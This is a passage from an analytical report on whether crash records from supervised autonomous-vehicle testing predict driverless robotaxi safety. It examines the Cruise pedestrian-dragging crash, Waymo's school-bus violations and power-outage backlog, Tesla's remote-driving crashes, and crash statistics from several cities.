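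The simulator must also avoid showing collisions that would not have happened. The new model wrongly showed a collision in 8 percent of 50 crash-free dashcam clips. On 100 clips of ordinary driving from a standard research dataset, none of the three models did so in more than 1 percent. In a set of 27,000 disengagements, a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce about 270 false contacts, ten times the number of prevented contacts that Waymo found, though that rate may be good enough for choosing a safe path.

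The best test of Waymo's estimate is the system's driverless record, but in 2020 that record was too short to show whether the estimate was right. At the estimated rate of 7.5 contacts per million miles, 65,000 driverless miles would produce 0.49 contacts on average, with a 39 percent chance of at least one. At the uncorrected rate of 3.1, they would produce 0.2, with an 18 percent chance of at least one. Waymo's driverless cars had one contact, in which another driver rear-ended a car that was slowing down. Waymo's safety drivers could rarely prevent that type of collision.

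## What changes when nobody is in the driver's seat

Waymo used simulations to correct the supervised record for takeovers, but safety drivers do more than take over to avoid collisions. They also move a car that has broken down, decide what to do after a crash, follow a police officer's hand signals and deal with passengers. In driverless operation, software or remote employees have to do these jobs, and supervised crash counts contain almost no information about how well they will do them. Even a perfect estimate of how the system drives therefore leaves out part of the driverless risk.

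### Stopping, getting unstuck and handling passengers

When a supervised car develops a fault, the safety driver can steer it to the curb, but a driverless car has to choose its own stopping place. Engineers call the result a minimal risk condition. The term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash (Koopman, 2024, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*), so the car may still be somewhere dangerous.

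Cruise, which began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, sorted faults into five levels, according to a technical analysis it commissioned and published (Cruise, 2024). At the third level, the car could still pull over and park. At the fourth, a backup system slowed it gradually while steering it away from places such as intersections. At the fifth, the car had lost its main driving system completely and stopped quickly in its own lane, wherever it was.

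Supervised testing can show how often faults occur that would make a driverless car stop itself, but usually not how the stop would turn out, because the safety driver takes over first. A company can rehearse these stops by telling the driver to let the car finish stopping, but its testers then choose the time and place. A real fault could leave the car stopped just past a blind curve.

A car can also get stuck when nothing is wrong with it, for example behind a delivery van that the system won't pass. A safety driver solves this in seconds by taking over. Without one, a remote employee has to find a way out, or the company has to send somebody. Smart Cities Dive notes that complaints about stranded Cruise cars began almost as soon as the service did.

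Passengers also lose the only employee who can see them directly. A safety driver can tell a frightened passenger not to step out into traffic, or call an ambulance for one who falls ill. In August 2023, a passenger was hurt when a driverless Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and no employee was in the car to help. Supervised rides can't show how passengers will behave alone, because an employee is always there.

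### The Cruise collision up to the first impact

Cruise's most serious crash involved several of these jobs at once. On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then started moving again with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show the company in the best possible light. The timeline below combines Exponent's figures with Koopman's reading of the two reports.

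| Seconds from the Cruise car's first contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal, and both cars are accelerating toward it |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet from the point of contact |
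| −0.25 | The Cruise system begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car comes to its first stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off again |
| 5.8 | The system detects a wheel-speed fault and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet farther on |

Exponent's braking calculation suggests that the car could have avoided the first impact if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, although Exponent concluded that it might not have been able to. According to the calculation, the car could have avoided her completely by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before contact. The Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before contact, so a system that treated that collision as a reason to brake would have had about 2.1 seconds to respond.

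A safety driver who was already worried about a pedestrian stranded in the next lane could have stopped the Cruise car in time, but one taken by surprise probably couldn't. Exponent puts a typical reaction to an expected hazard at night at 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, which would have been fast enough, and to an unexpected one at 2 to 3 seconds, which is mostly too slow. Koopman thinks a safety driver might also have slowed down earlier. The car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the system predicted that she would be gone when the car arrived.

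### The second movement

The argument that a safety driver would have helped is much stronger for what happened after the first stop. How Cruise's system responded to a collision depended partly on where on the car the impact occurred. Just before contact, the pedestrian was so close to the car that its lidar, which measures distance with lasers, could detect only her raised leg. The system placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and registered a side impact. It then tried to pull over, whereas after a frontal impact it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

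The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but Cruise's map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the system did not classify the spot as a suitable stopping place. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved off again and reached 7.7 mph. A camera on its left side showed the pedestrian's legs the whole time, but the system did not recognize them as part of a person. The car stopped only because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the system treated as a fault. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

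Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over without their advice. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation before moving would have prevented the dragging.

According to Exponent, an alert human driver would have avoided the dragging, because they would have felt the impact and checked what had happened before driving on. Koopman also concludes that a safety driver could have prevented it, and that Cruise had removed its drivers too early. The evidence is better for the conclusion about the dragging, because a driver who feels a car run over something would almost certainly hold the brake. Whether Cruise removed its drivers too early depends on its whole record, not one crash.

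### What supervised testing could have shown

Ordinary test drives with a safety driver aboard could have exposed some of the faults behind the crash: the map error, the tendency to accelerate toward people in crosswalks, and the system's failure to keep track of a person after something unusual happened to them. NHTSA already knew of other Cruise cars getting too close to people. Its investigation drew on two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

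The faulty response after a collision was much harder to find on the road. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven a little over 5 million miles in all before the crash, by Quinn Emanuel's count. At the estimated rates, the chance of no such collision in 5 million miles is between 61 and 95 percent.

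Even much more supervised driving might not have revealed the problem, because the safety driver would normally take over at the moment of impact, before the software could control what the car did next. Waymo's 2020 simulation method would probably have missed it too, because Waymo's engineers graded only the impact, not whether the car would then drive away with someone underneath.

Cruise could have found the fault by testing that moment directly, with dummies on a closed track or with simulated collisions that continue past the first contact. After the crash, its engineers reviewed old driving data and ran extensive simulations of similar situations, and within about three weeks they had identified when the fault could recur. By then the collision software had been in use for two years. The recall covered 950 driverless systems. Cruise cautiously sent the corrected software to its supervised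 cars first, but safety drivers would usually prevent the correction from being tested in a real collision too.

### Whether to move the car after a crash

A car that stays put after a collision may block traffic or an ambulance, while one that moves may injure somebody further. A safety driver can get out and look, but software has to follow a rule that its designers chose in advance. Before the October crash, San Francisco officials had repeatedly complained that Cruise's cars blocked streets and got in the way of emergency crews. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged the company to make its cars clear the road quickly. If so, the effort to keep streets clear increased the risk that a car would injure someone further after a collision.

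With no driver in the car, someone else also had to call for help. A bystander called 911 about two minutes after the Cruise crash, and Koopman found no indication that the company or its contractors ever did. When emergency crews arrived six minutes later, they had to ask remote staff, through the car, to keep it still.

Waymo handled a less severe collision much better. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that on January 23, 2026, one of the company's empty cars hit a 9-year-old who had run out from between stopped vehicles in Santa Monica, California. The car was traveling at 17 mph when it braked. It stopped almost immediately after the impact and stayed in its lane. A remote employee in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it waited for the police. This was an easier case than one with a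 person under the car, because the child had minor injuries and had got up and walked away.

Waymo also has a specially trained response team in the United States that handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo can rehearse this team's procedures in supervised tests, but in a real emergency during those tests, the safety driver would normally respond first.

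### When remote assistance gives the wrong answer

Axios reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistance employees on duty worldwide at any time to advise some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They can answer questions, but they can't watch each car continuously the way a safety driver does.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their cars needed help from remote operators, and all seven refused to disclose it (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). That leaves a large gap in any comparison with supervised operation. A system that needs help once every 10,000 miles depends on people much less than one that needs it every mile, even if both have the same crash rate.

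The companies disclosed more about delay, though Tesla and Aurora gave no figures. Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US staff and 250 for those in the Philippines. May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds. At 25 mph, a car travels about 9 feet in 250 milliseconds, so advice about a moving hazard can be out of date when it arrives. The delay hardly matters when staff are advising a stationary car about a closed road.

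Every company also told Markey's office that its system would ignore dangerous advice. An incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, casts doubt on this. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then prompted a remote employee to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding, but hit nobody.

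Neither the lack of a US license nor a slow connection seems a likely explanation, though Markey's office asks about both. The employee was in Michigan, and Waymo's staff without US licenses work overseas. A delay of a fraction of a second wouldn't hide a stationary bus. The employee may have had a poor view or made a mistake, but the NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Whatever the cause, the system had made the right decision and changed it because of the employee's input, which a forecast based only on the system's own driving would not predict.

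### School buses in Austin

Austin's school district documented 23 incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, including the one on January 12, according to Education Week (2026). A software fault contributed to the violations, as did remote staff. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the fault, which Waymo identified, could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then continue. Waymo updated the software on November 17, 2025, and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, but the violations continued.

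Waymo argues that its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses and said that none of the incidents involved a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The cars may be safer; on January 12, five human drivers passed the same stopped bus. But we can't tell from 23 violations without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met and how often human drivers pass buses under the same conditions.

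These violations could also be absent from a supervised record. If a safety driver braked before the car passed the bus and no child was in the road, a simulation of the takeover would show no contact. A crash forecast would then count the takeover as harmless, even though the system had been about to break a rule that protects children who might step out.

### A power outage that affected the whole fleet

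When every car has a safety driver, each car has help even if many get into difficulty at once, whereas remote staff can run out of time to help them all. On December 20, 2025, a power outage that at one point affected 130,000 customers turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo cars stopping mid-ride with their hazard lights flashing.

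Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of requests caused a backlog. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion.

Suppose 70 remote employees each need 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can handle 140 requests a minute, so they can keep up if 100 arrive each minute. If the number doubles to 200, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes 600 cars are waiting. A test with a few cars, or on a day when only one traffic light is out, would not reveal this limit.

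According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the outage also disrupted cellular networks, which can cut cars off from remote staff entirely. Stanford CIS points out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free them in a particular order, which is hard if the software treats every car as a separate problem.

Waymo announced that it was suspending service a little after 7 p.m., and its cars were back on the roads on Sunday afternoon, according to Mission Local (2025). It told the fleet to pull over and returned the cars to their depots in waves. It later updated the software to give cars more information about regional outages, Smart Cities Dive reports. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco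 Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he said regulators should now require proof that companies can handle an earthquake. That demand is reasonable because a crash rate per million miles doesn't measure the risk of hundreds of cars blocking fire trucks on the same day.

### Remote driving and Tesla's crashes

The automated system's record doesn't measure how safely a remote driver will handle the car. Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can drive its cars at up to 10 mph. The company uses remote driving to move cars out of difficult positions without waiting for field staff or emergency crews, according to Samaa TV. Waymo lets specially trained staff drive its cars remotely at only 2 mph, and said in February 2026 that it had not used remote driving outside training, according to WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the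 Humans Involved*.

Three of Tesla's federal crash reports involve remote driving. Electrek (2026) describes the first two, both in Austin. In July 2025, a car would not move forward, so the safety monitor aboard asked for help. A remote driver took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, a monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote driver hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. Neither car was carrying passengers.

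The third crash happened in Houston, where the car hit a stump. Its report was the first of 22 from Tesla to list a remote driver as the person driving, according to ArenaEV's *The illusion of driverless Teslas revealed by latest NHTSA report*. That entry shows who was in control, but not whether a monitor was also in the car.

The monitors in Austin did not prevent the crashes, although Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that both were behind the wheel, where they should have been able to brake. They may have assumed that the remote driver could see the obstacle, much as safety drivers can assume that the system is about to stop.

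Noah Goodall, an independent researcher, told WIRED that the two Austin crashes raise questions about how much remote drivers can see, how sharp the picture is and how late it reaches them. The picture takes time to reach the driver, and the driver's command takes time to return. If each takes 150 milliseconds, a car moving at 9 mph travels an extra 4 feet before it responds. That could be enough to hit a fence in a tight space. But a driver with a clear view should normally allow for the delay at such a low speed, so a limited view seems at least as likely a cause as delay.

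Tesla does not disclose how often its staff drive cars remotely, so three crashes can't show how risky the practice is. Three crashes in 100 attempts would be alarming, while three in 100,000 low-speed maneuvers might be acceptable. The crashes do show that freeing a stuck car has its own risks, which the company should include in any forecast of driverless crashes.

### How other people react to an empty car

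Removing the driver could also change how other people behave. A pedestrian who can't make eye contact with anyone might wait longer before crossing, or might step out more boldly, assuming the car will always stop. Either reaction would change the situations the car encounters, so a forecast based on supervised miles would be inaccurate even if the software drove exactly as before.

The major incident investigations offer little direct evidence on whether people act differently around a car with an empty driver's seat. The Cruise pedestrian was apparently trying to get the attention of oncoming drivers in the far lanes when the Nissan hit her, and Koopman notes that the published analysis doesn't mention whether she had tried to make eye contact with the Cruise car. In Austin, the driver behind the Waymo followed it past the school bus, but may well have done the same behind a human driver.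 Hostility toward robotaxis doesn't depend on an empty seat, since passing pedestrians vandalized two Uber test cars with safety drivers aboard.

Any effect of an empty driver's seat on how other people behave should be smaller when they can't see into it. Most of Waymo's actual supervised contacts in the 2020 study were rear-end collisions, and a driver behind a robotaxi often can't tell whether anyone is at the wheel. The effect could be larger at crosswalks and four-way stops, where people often use a glance or a wave to decide who goes first. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare the same car on the same streets with a visible driver and without one.

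### What removing the driver improves

Some changes favor the driverless car. Without a safety driver, nobody can brake for a false alarm or swerve into a parked car to avoid a danger that the system was already handling. Control no longer passes from software to a surprised person in the middle of a maneuver, although remote drivers can still take over.

Removing the safety driver makes the car safer overall only if these gains exceed the losses. The very good system from the earlier example would crash 0.2 times per million miles without a safety driver, compared with 0.6 with one. Removing its drivers would therefore make it safer as long as stuck cars, remote staff and the other new risks added fewer than 0.4 crashes per million miles. An immature system might crash ten times per million miles without safety drivers, who would prevent nine of those crashes and cause 0.5 others. Removing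 them would raise the crash rate from 1.5 to 10 per million miles, before counting any new risks.

Removing the driver can also lead to safer design. In Tempe, Uber delayed emergency braking and relied on the safety driver to step in, an option engineers don't have when nobody is in the driver's seat. But if they change the braking software when they remove the driver, the supervised miles become a poorer guide to how the car will handle the situations where braking matters most.

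## Crash records with and without a driver

Removing the safety driver takes away some protection and some sources of error, and may also lead engineers to change the software. Crash records with and without a safety driver should show the combined effect. If supervised miles predict driverless crashes well, a company's driverless cars should crash about as often as it calculated beforehand.

### What a fair comparison needs

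The cleanest test would be an experiment in which a company ran identical cars with the same software on the same streets in the same months, put safety drivers in a random half of them, and counted every crash in the same way. If the supervised half had 3.1 contacts per million miles, as Waymo's cars did in the 2020 study, and the driverless half had twice that rate, each half would need to drive about 8 million miles for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

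None of the records below come from such an experiment, so each comparison also reflects differences in company, software, place, period or reporting rule. Waymo (2023) similarly said that comparisons between self-driving systems should account for road types, traffic and pedestrian density, weather and hours of operation.

The reporting rule alone can change a crash rate several times over. In Chen and Shladover's San Francisco data, Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1 crashes per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by insurers, reports 1.56 for the same company and city. The periods differ, but most of the gap comes from what each paper counts. Chen and Shladover include minor crashes that Waymo had to report to NHTSA, while Teoh and colleagues include only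 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

Until June 2025, NHTSA required companies to report any physical contact if the system had been on within 30 seconds of the crash. It then raised the reporting threshold closer to the one police use. Companies have never had to tell NHTSA how far their cars drive. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage but not its supervised mileage, so the federal data include its supervised crashes but not the miles needed to calculate a crash rate. California's DMV collects both crash reports and mileage, so the fullest comparison of driving with and without a safety driver comes from San Francisco.

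### Supervised and driverless cars in San Francisco

Chen and Shladover compared crashes on San Francisco's streets, excluding freeways, for human Uber drivers, test cars with safety drivers, and the driverless cars of Waymo and Cruise. The group with safety drivers combines cars from Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and, until June 2021, Lyft.

| Cars | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | Crashes with injuries |
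|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, human drivers, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 | 24.0% |
| Supervised test cars, December 2019 to November 2022 | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 | 15.9% |
| Waymo driverless, September 2022 to August 2023 | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 | 0% |
| Cruise driverless, unpaid rides, March 2022 to August 2023 | 461,000 | 27 | 58.6 | 0% |
| Cruise driverless, paid rides, June 2022 to August 2023 | 266,000 | 17 | 63.9 | 11.8% |

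Chen and Shladover warn that the driverless samples are too small to support conclusions about whether the systems are safer than human drivers. The warning matters more for Waymo than for Cruise. Waymo had 14 driverless crashes, and the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate runs from about 8 to 24 per million miles, or from half to one and a half times the supervised group's rate. Cruise's two programs together had 44 crashes in 727,000 miles, or 61 per million, with an interval of 44 to 81. Chance can't explain the difference between Cruise's driverless cars and the supervised group.

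The supervised crash rate pools Cruise with other companies, so comparing it with Cruise's driverless rate can't establish that removing the driver made Cruise's cars crash four times as often. Suppose Cruise drove 1 million of the 9.2 million supervised miles and had 60 of the 145 crashes. The other companies would then have had 85 crashes in 8.2 million miles, about 10 per million, and the pooled rate would still be 15.7 per million miles. In that case, Cruise's cars would have crashed just as often with safety drivers as without them. If Cruise's supervised rate was instead close to the average, its rate roughly quadrupled. The DMV's files list miles and crashes by company, so researchers could work out which happened.

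Waymo's result is just as hard to interpret, even though its driverless rate almost equals the pooled supervised rate. Suppose its own supervised rate in San Francisco had also been 15.7 crashes per million miles, and its safety drivers had prevented 59 percent of contacts, as estimated for Phoenix. Without safety drivers, its cars would then have had about 38 crashes per million miles, but they had 14. The later software may have been much better, or Waymo's supervised cars may already have been crashing less than the pooled average. The driverless cars also benefited from doing more of their driving at night, when fewer people are on the streets.

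Two features of the supervised data matter when using the 15.7 figure as a forecast. Chen and Shladover included 26 crashes in which the system had disengaged just beforehand, which avoids counting a late takeover as manual driving. The test car was stationary in 72 of the 145 crashes, about half, and in those neither the system nor the driver had much to do.

The match between supervised cars and Uber drivers, at 15.7 and 15.5, is also less exact than it looks. Uber's drivers may not have told the company about every crash, whereas test fleets had to report even very minor ones. Two other studies of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco found 36 and 51 crashes per million miles, although Chen and Shladover suspect that these estimates count some crashes twice. The supervised cars may therefore have been about as safe as human drivers or considerably safer, depending on which human figure is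 right.

### Waymo's first million driverless miles

Waymo is the only company with a published forecast that can be checked. Its 2020 simulations of takeovers implied about 7.5 contacts per million miles without a safety driver. Waymo's cars had 20 contacts in their first million driverless miles, according to a company study that Chen and Shladover summarize. This was 2.7 times the forecast and more than six times the raw rate with a safety driver, which was 3.1 per million miles.

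Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If the true rate had been 7.5 contacts per million miles, the chance of 20 or more in a million miles would have been about 1 in 9,000. The forecast was uncertain because it was based on 46 contacts, but even with a true rate of 10, the chance would have been only about 1 in 300.

Waymo's expansion to San Francisco explains little of the difference between the forecast, which came from the Phoenix area, and the driverless record. According to Teoh and colleagues, Waymo drove about 856,000 driverless miles in Phoenix from 2020 to 2022 and only 70,000 in San Francisco. Even if every remaining mile of the first million was in San Francisco, the city would account for 144,000 miles. At the rate Chen and Shladover found there, Waymo would have had two contacts in those miles, which leaves 18 in Phoenix. Phoenix is large and varied, however, and Waymo may well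 have driven different streets there once it went driverless.

The forecast was also for 2019 software, while the driverless cars ran later versions in the traffic of 2020 to early 2023. Better software should have reduced the number of contacts. If it did, something else must have raised the number by more than the gap.

Waymo's car was stationary in 11 of the 20 contacts. The 2020 study's supervised cars had 13 rear-end contacts in 6.1 million miles, or about 2 per million, most of them while stopped or moving slowly. Contacts with a stationary car had thus become several times more frequent, and a safety driver can rarely prevent those. So most of the forecast's shortfall probably didn't arise because the simulations missed contacts that takeovers had prevented. Busier streets could explain it. The driverless cars could also have stopped in more awkward places, or stayed there longer because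 nobody was aboard to move them, which would be a real effect of removing the driver.

The forecast did better on severe contacts. In the 2020 study, eight of the actual and simulated contacts were bad enough to set off an airbag, about 1.3 per million miles. Of the 20 driverless contacts, two met the criteria for a federal program that investigates crashes and 18 were minor. Waymo had no reported injuries. The two measures of severity differ, and two events in 1 million miles are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.2 to 7 per million. Schwall and colleagues had warned of very large statistical noise at 6 million miles, and the noise is larger at 1 million.

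### Insurance claims

Insurance claims data avoid part of the reporting problem, because a person whose car is damaged has the same reason to file a claim whether or not a safety driver was aboard. They also leave out many trivial contacts. When another driver rear-ends a stopped Waymo, Waymo's insurer usually doesn't have to pay, so a count of claims against Waymo should include fewer of the collisions that nobody in the Waymo could have prevented.

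The first study by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re used claims from San Francisco and Phoenix and separated miles with a safety driver from miles without one. According to Chen and Shladover's summary, the driverless cars had no injury claims and 0.78 property-damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for privately owned cars in the same zip codes. The driverless mileage was 3.8 million, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance pricing.

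These figures amount to three property-damage claims. The confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.3 per million miles, so even its upper end is below the human rate. For injury claims, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.8 per million miles. Chen and Shladover caution that Swiss Re had to estimate how far its insured drivers had driven, and that the study merged two very different cities.

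Combining results from different cities is a bigger problem for comparing the two modes than for comparing Waymo with humans. If Waymo did most of its driverless miles in Phoenix and a larger share of its supervised miles in San Francisco, the claim rates would differ even if safety drivers made no difference. Splitting the results by city would fix this, but three claims are too few to split usefully. Claims, like crash reports, also leave out crashes that the safety driver prevented.

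Later studies mostly compare driverless cars with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) excluded all testing with a person behind the wheel and found 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles than for human drivers. A second Swiss Re study, covering 25.3 million miles in four cities, found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. These studies provide much better evidence about whether Waymo's driverless cars are safe, but little evidence about whether the supervised miles could have predicted it.

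### Tesla before and after it removed the monitors

Tesla's record seems closer to a before-and-after test. The company began running its Austin robotaxis with safety monitors in June 2025 and started removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. Both periods fall within about a year, and the same federal reporting rule covers both, because Tesla's first reported crashes date from July 2025, after NHTSA had changed its reporting threshold.

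Between July and November 2025, Tesla reported nine crashes in about 500,000 miles, all with a monitor aboard (Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*). CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* agrees with that count. It found 14 crashes in the federal data through January 2026, five of them in December and January, leaving nine before December. The mileage is less certain. DonanımHaber's *Tesla'nın robotaksileri insan sürücülerden daha fazla kaza yapıyor olabilir*, a Turkish news report, traces it to a chart in Tesla's results for the last quarter of 2025. The news site Electrek extended the same data to about 800,000 miles by mid-January, according to Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers*.

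*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by Brad Munchen, has the fullest count of driverless crashes. It lists 24 in NHTSA's data, the first in May, and puts driverless mileage at nearly 2 million through September.

| Mode | Period | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor aboard | July to November 2025 | 9 | About 500,000 | 18 |
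| Monitor aboard | July 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 14 | About 800,000 | 17.5 |
| Driverless | January 22 to September 2026 | 24 | Nearly 2 million | 12 |

Tesla's statements only partly support the 2 million figure. On its July 2026 earnings call, the company claimed more than 380,000 driverless miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). To reach 2 million by the end of September, the fleet would have had to average about 23,000 miles a day for the next ten weeks. The figure is plausible, because two or three hundred busy cars could drive that much and Tesla's fleet was growing fast. But if the true total were 1.5 million, the driverless crash rate would be 16 per million miles and most of the fall would disappear.

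Tesla must be using "notable" in a narrow sense, because Motorhead counts three driverless crashes in each of May, June and July, nine in August and six in September. Tesla's July mileage suggests that crashes grew more slowly than miles, although Motorhead argues the opposite. The cars had six to nine crashes in their first 380,000 miles, or 16 to 24 per million miles, and the other 15 to 18 in about 1.6 million miles, or 9 to 11 per million. The number of crashes jumped in August mainly because the cars drove many more miles.

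Chance could also account for the whole difference between the two modes. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 8 to 34 crashes per million miles with a safety driver (nine crashes) and 8 to 18 without one (24 crashes). If the true rates were identical, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in three.

Even a real fall in the crash rate wouldn't show that the monitored record had predicted the driverless one. If the monitors prevented no crashes, the system's own rate in 2025 was 18, and better software or easier roads cut it by a third to 12. The monitored record then accurately reflected how the cars drove alone. If the monitors prevented half of all crashes, the system's own rate in 2025 was 36, and Tesla cut it by two thirds to 12. The monitored record then understated the system's crash rate by half, and Tesla's improvements hid the error. The crash reports that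 NHTSA received would be the same in both cases.

The crashes give some reason to think the monitors weren't preventing much, although the data leave out any crashes they did prevent, for example by stopping a car from running a red light. Three of the first 14 crashes happened while the car was reversing, two of them into a pole or a tree, and Jacobs describes the monitors as sitting in the front passenger seat, where the view behind is poor. Others involved fixed objects at low speed.

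Besides changing its use of monitors, Tesla expanded beyond Austin and updated its software. It could also choose where to go driverless first, and it would have made sense to start with the streets its cars handled best. By Motorhead's count, remote drivers were at the controls in five of Tesla's crashes. Up to three of those could be among the 24, and excluding them would lower the driverless rate to 10.5. Recent counts may also rise. Tesla first reported one July 2025 crash as property damage only, then revised the report in December to show that someone had been hospitalized.

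A better comparison would cover monitored and driverless cars over the same months, so that a year of software updates wouldn't skew it. Motorhead counts 19 monitored crashes in all, five more than the 14 through January, so Tesla kept running some cars with monitors while others drove alone. Those five crashes happened in the same months as the driverless driving, presumably with similar software. Tesla would have to publish the monitored miles for those months to make the comparison possible, and no federal rule requires it to.

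Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, says that the Cybercab, Tesla's newer vehicle, had crashed eight times by about two months after the driverless service began. To calculate a crash rate with or without a driver, we would also need to know how many of the crashed cars had a test driver aboard and how far Cybercabs had driven in each mode. A test drive with an employee at the controls should count as supervised, even though Tesla designed the Cybercab for driverless service. The Model Y's monitored miles are also less relevant to Tesla's fleet as a whole now that it includes the Cybercab, because a different body and different sensor positions can change what the system detects.

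Dagens compares Tesla's one crash per 57,000 miles with Waymo's one per 98,000 over 127 million driverless miles. The real gap is probably wider because the companies reported many of these miles under different rules. Waymo drove at least 50 million of its miles before 2025, when companies still had to report even the slightest contact, while all of Tesla's miles fall under the newer, more lenient rule.

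### How much Waymo's driverless rate varies by city

Teoh and colleagues provide the best independent figures for how Waymo's cars perform without a driver. They read the narratives of 736 crashes on public roads between July 2021 and December 2024 in which a self-driving system was on, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159. Their judgments were subjective but correlated with police involvement, which appeared in the reports of 68 percent of the crashes they marked yes and 16 percent of those they marked no.

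| City | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo per million miles | Human drivers per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Overall, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. Austin's figure is based on two crashes and is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million miles, so it is not good evidence that Waymo did worse there.

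San Francisco's driverless crash rate was 42 percent higher than Phoenix's, with the same company and the same coding. Some of that gap may be chance, but a forecaster who applies a supervised record from one city to driverless cars in another should expect an error of this size even if removing the safety driver has no effect.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies even more, partly for reasons unrelated to Waymo. Arizona's threshold for a police report is $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so the human crash rate in Phoenix probably includes more minor crashes. The human figures for San Francisco also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly within the city. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to Waymo's future cities or to other companies.

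Injury rates are a poor way to compare the two modes because a supervised car always has at least one person inside who could get hurt, while a driverless car may be empty. Of the 64 driverless Waymos in these crashes, 31 had nobody inside. Of those 31 crashes, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 in which the car was carrying someone.

### The kinds of crash that appear without a driver

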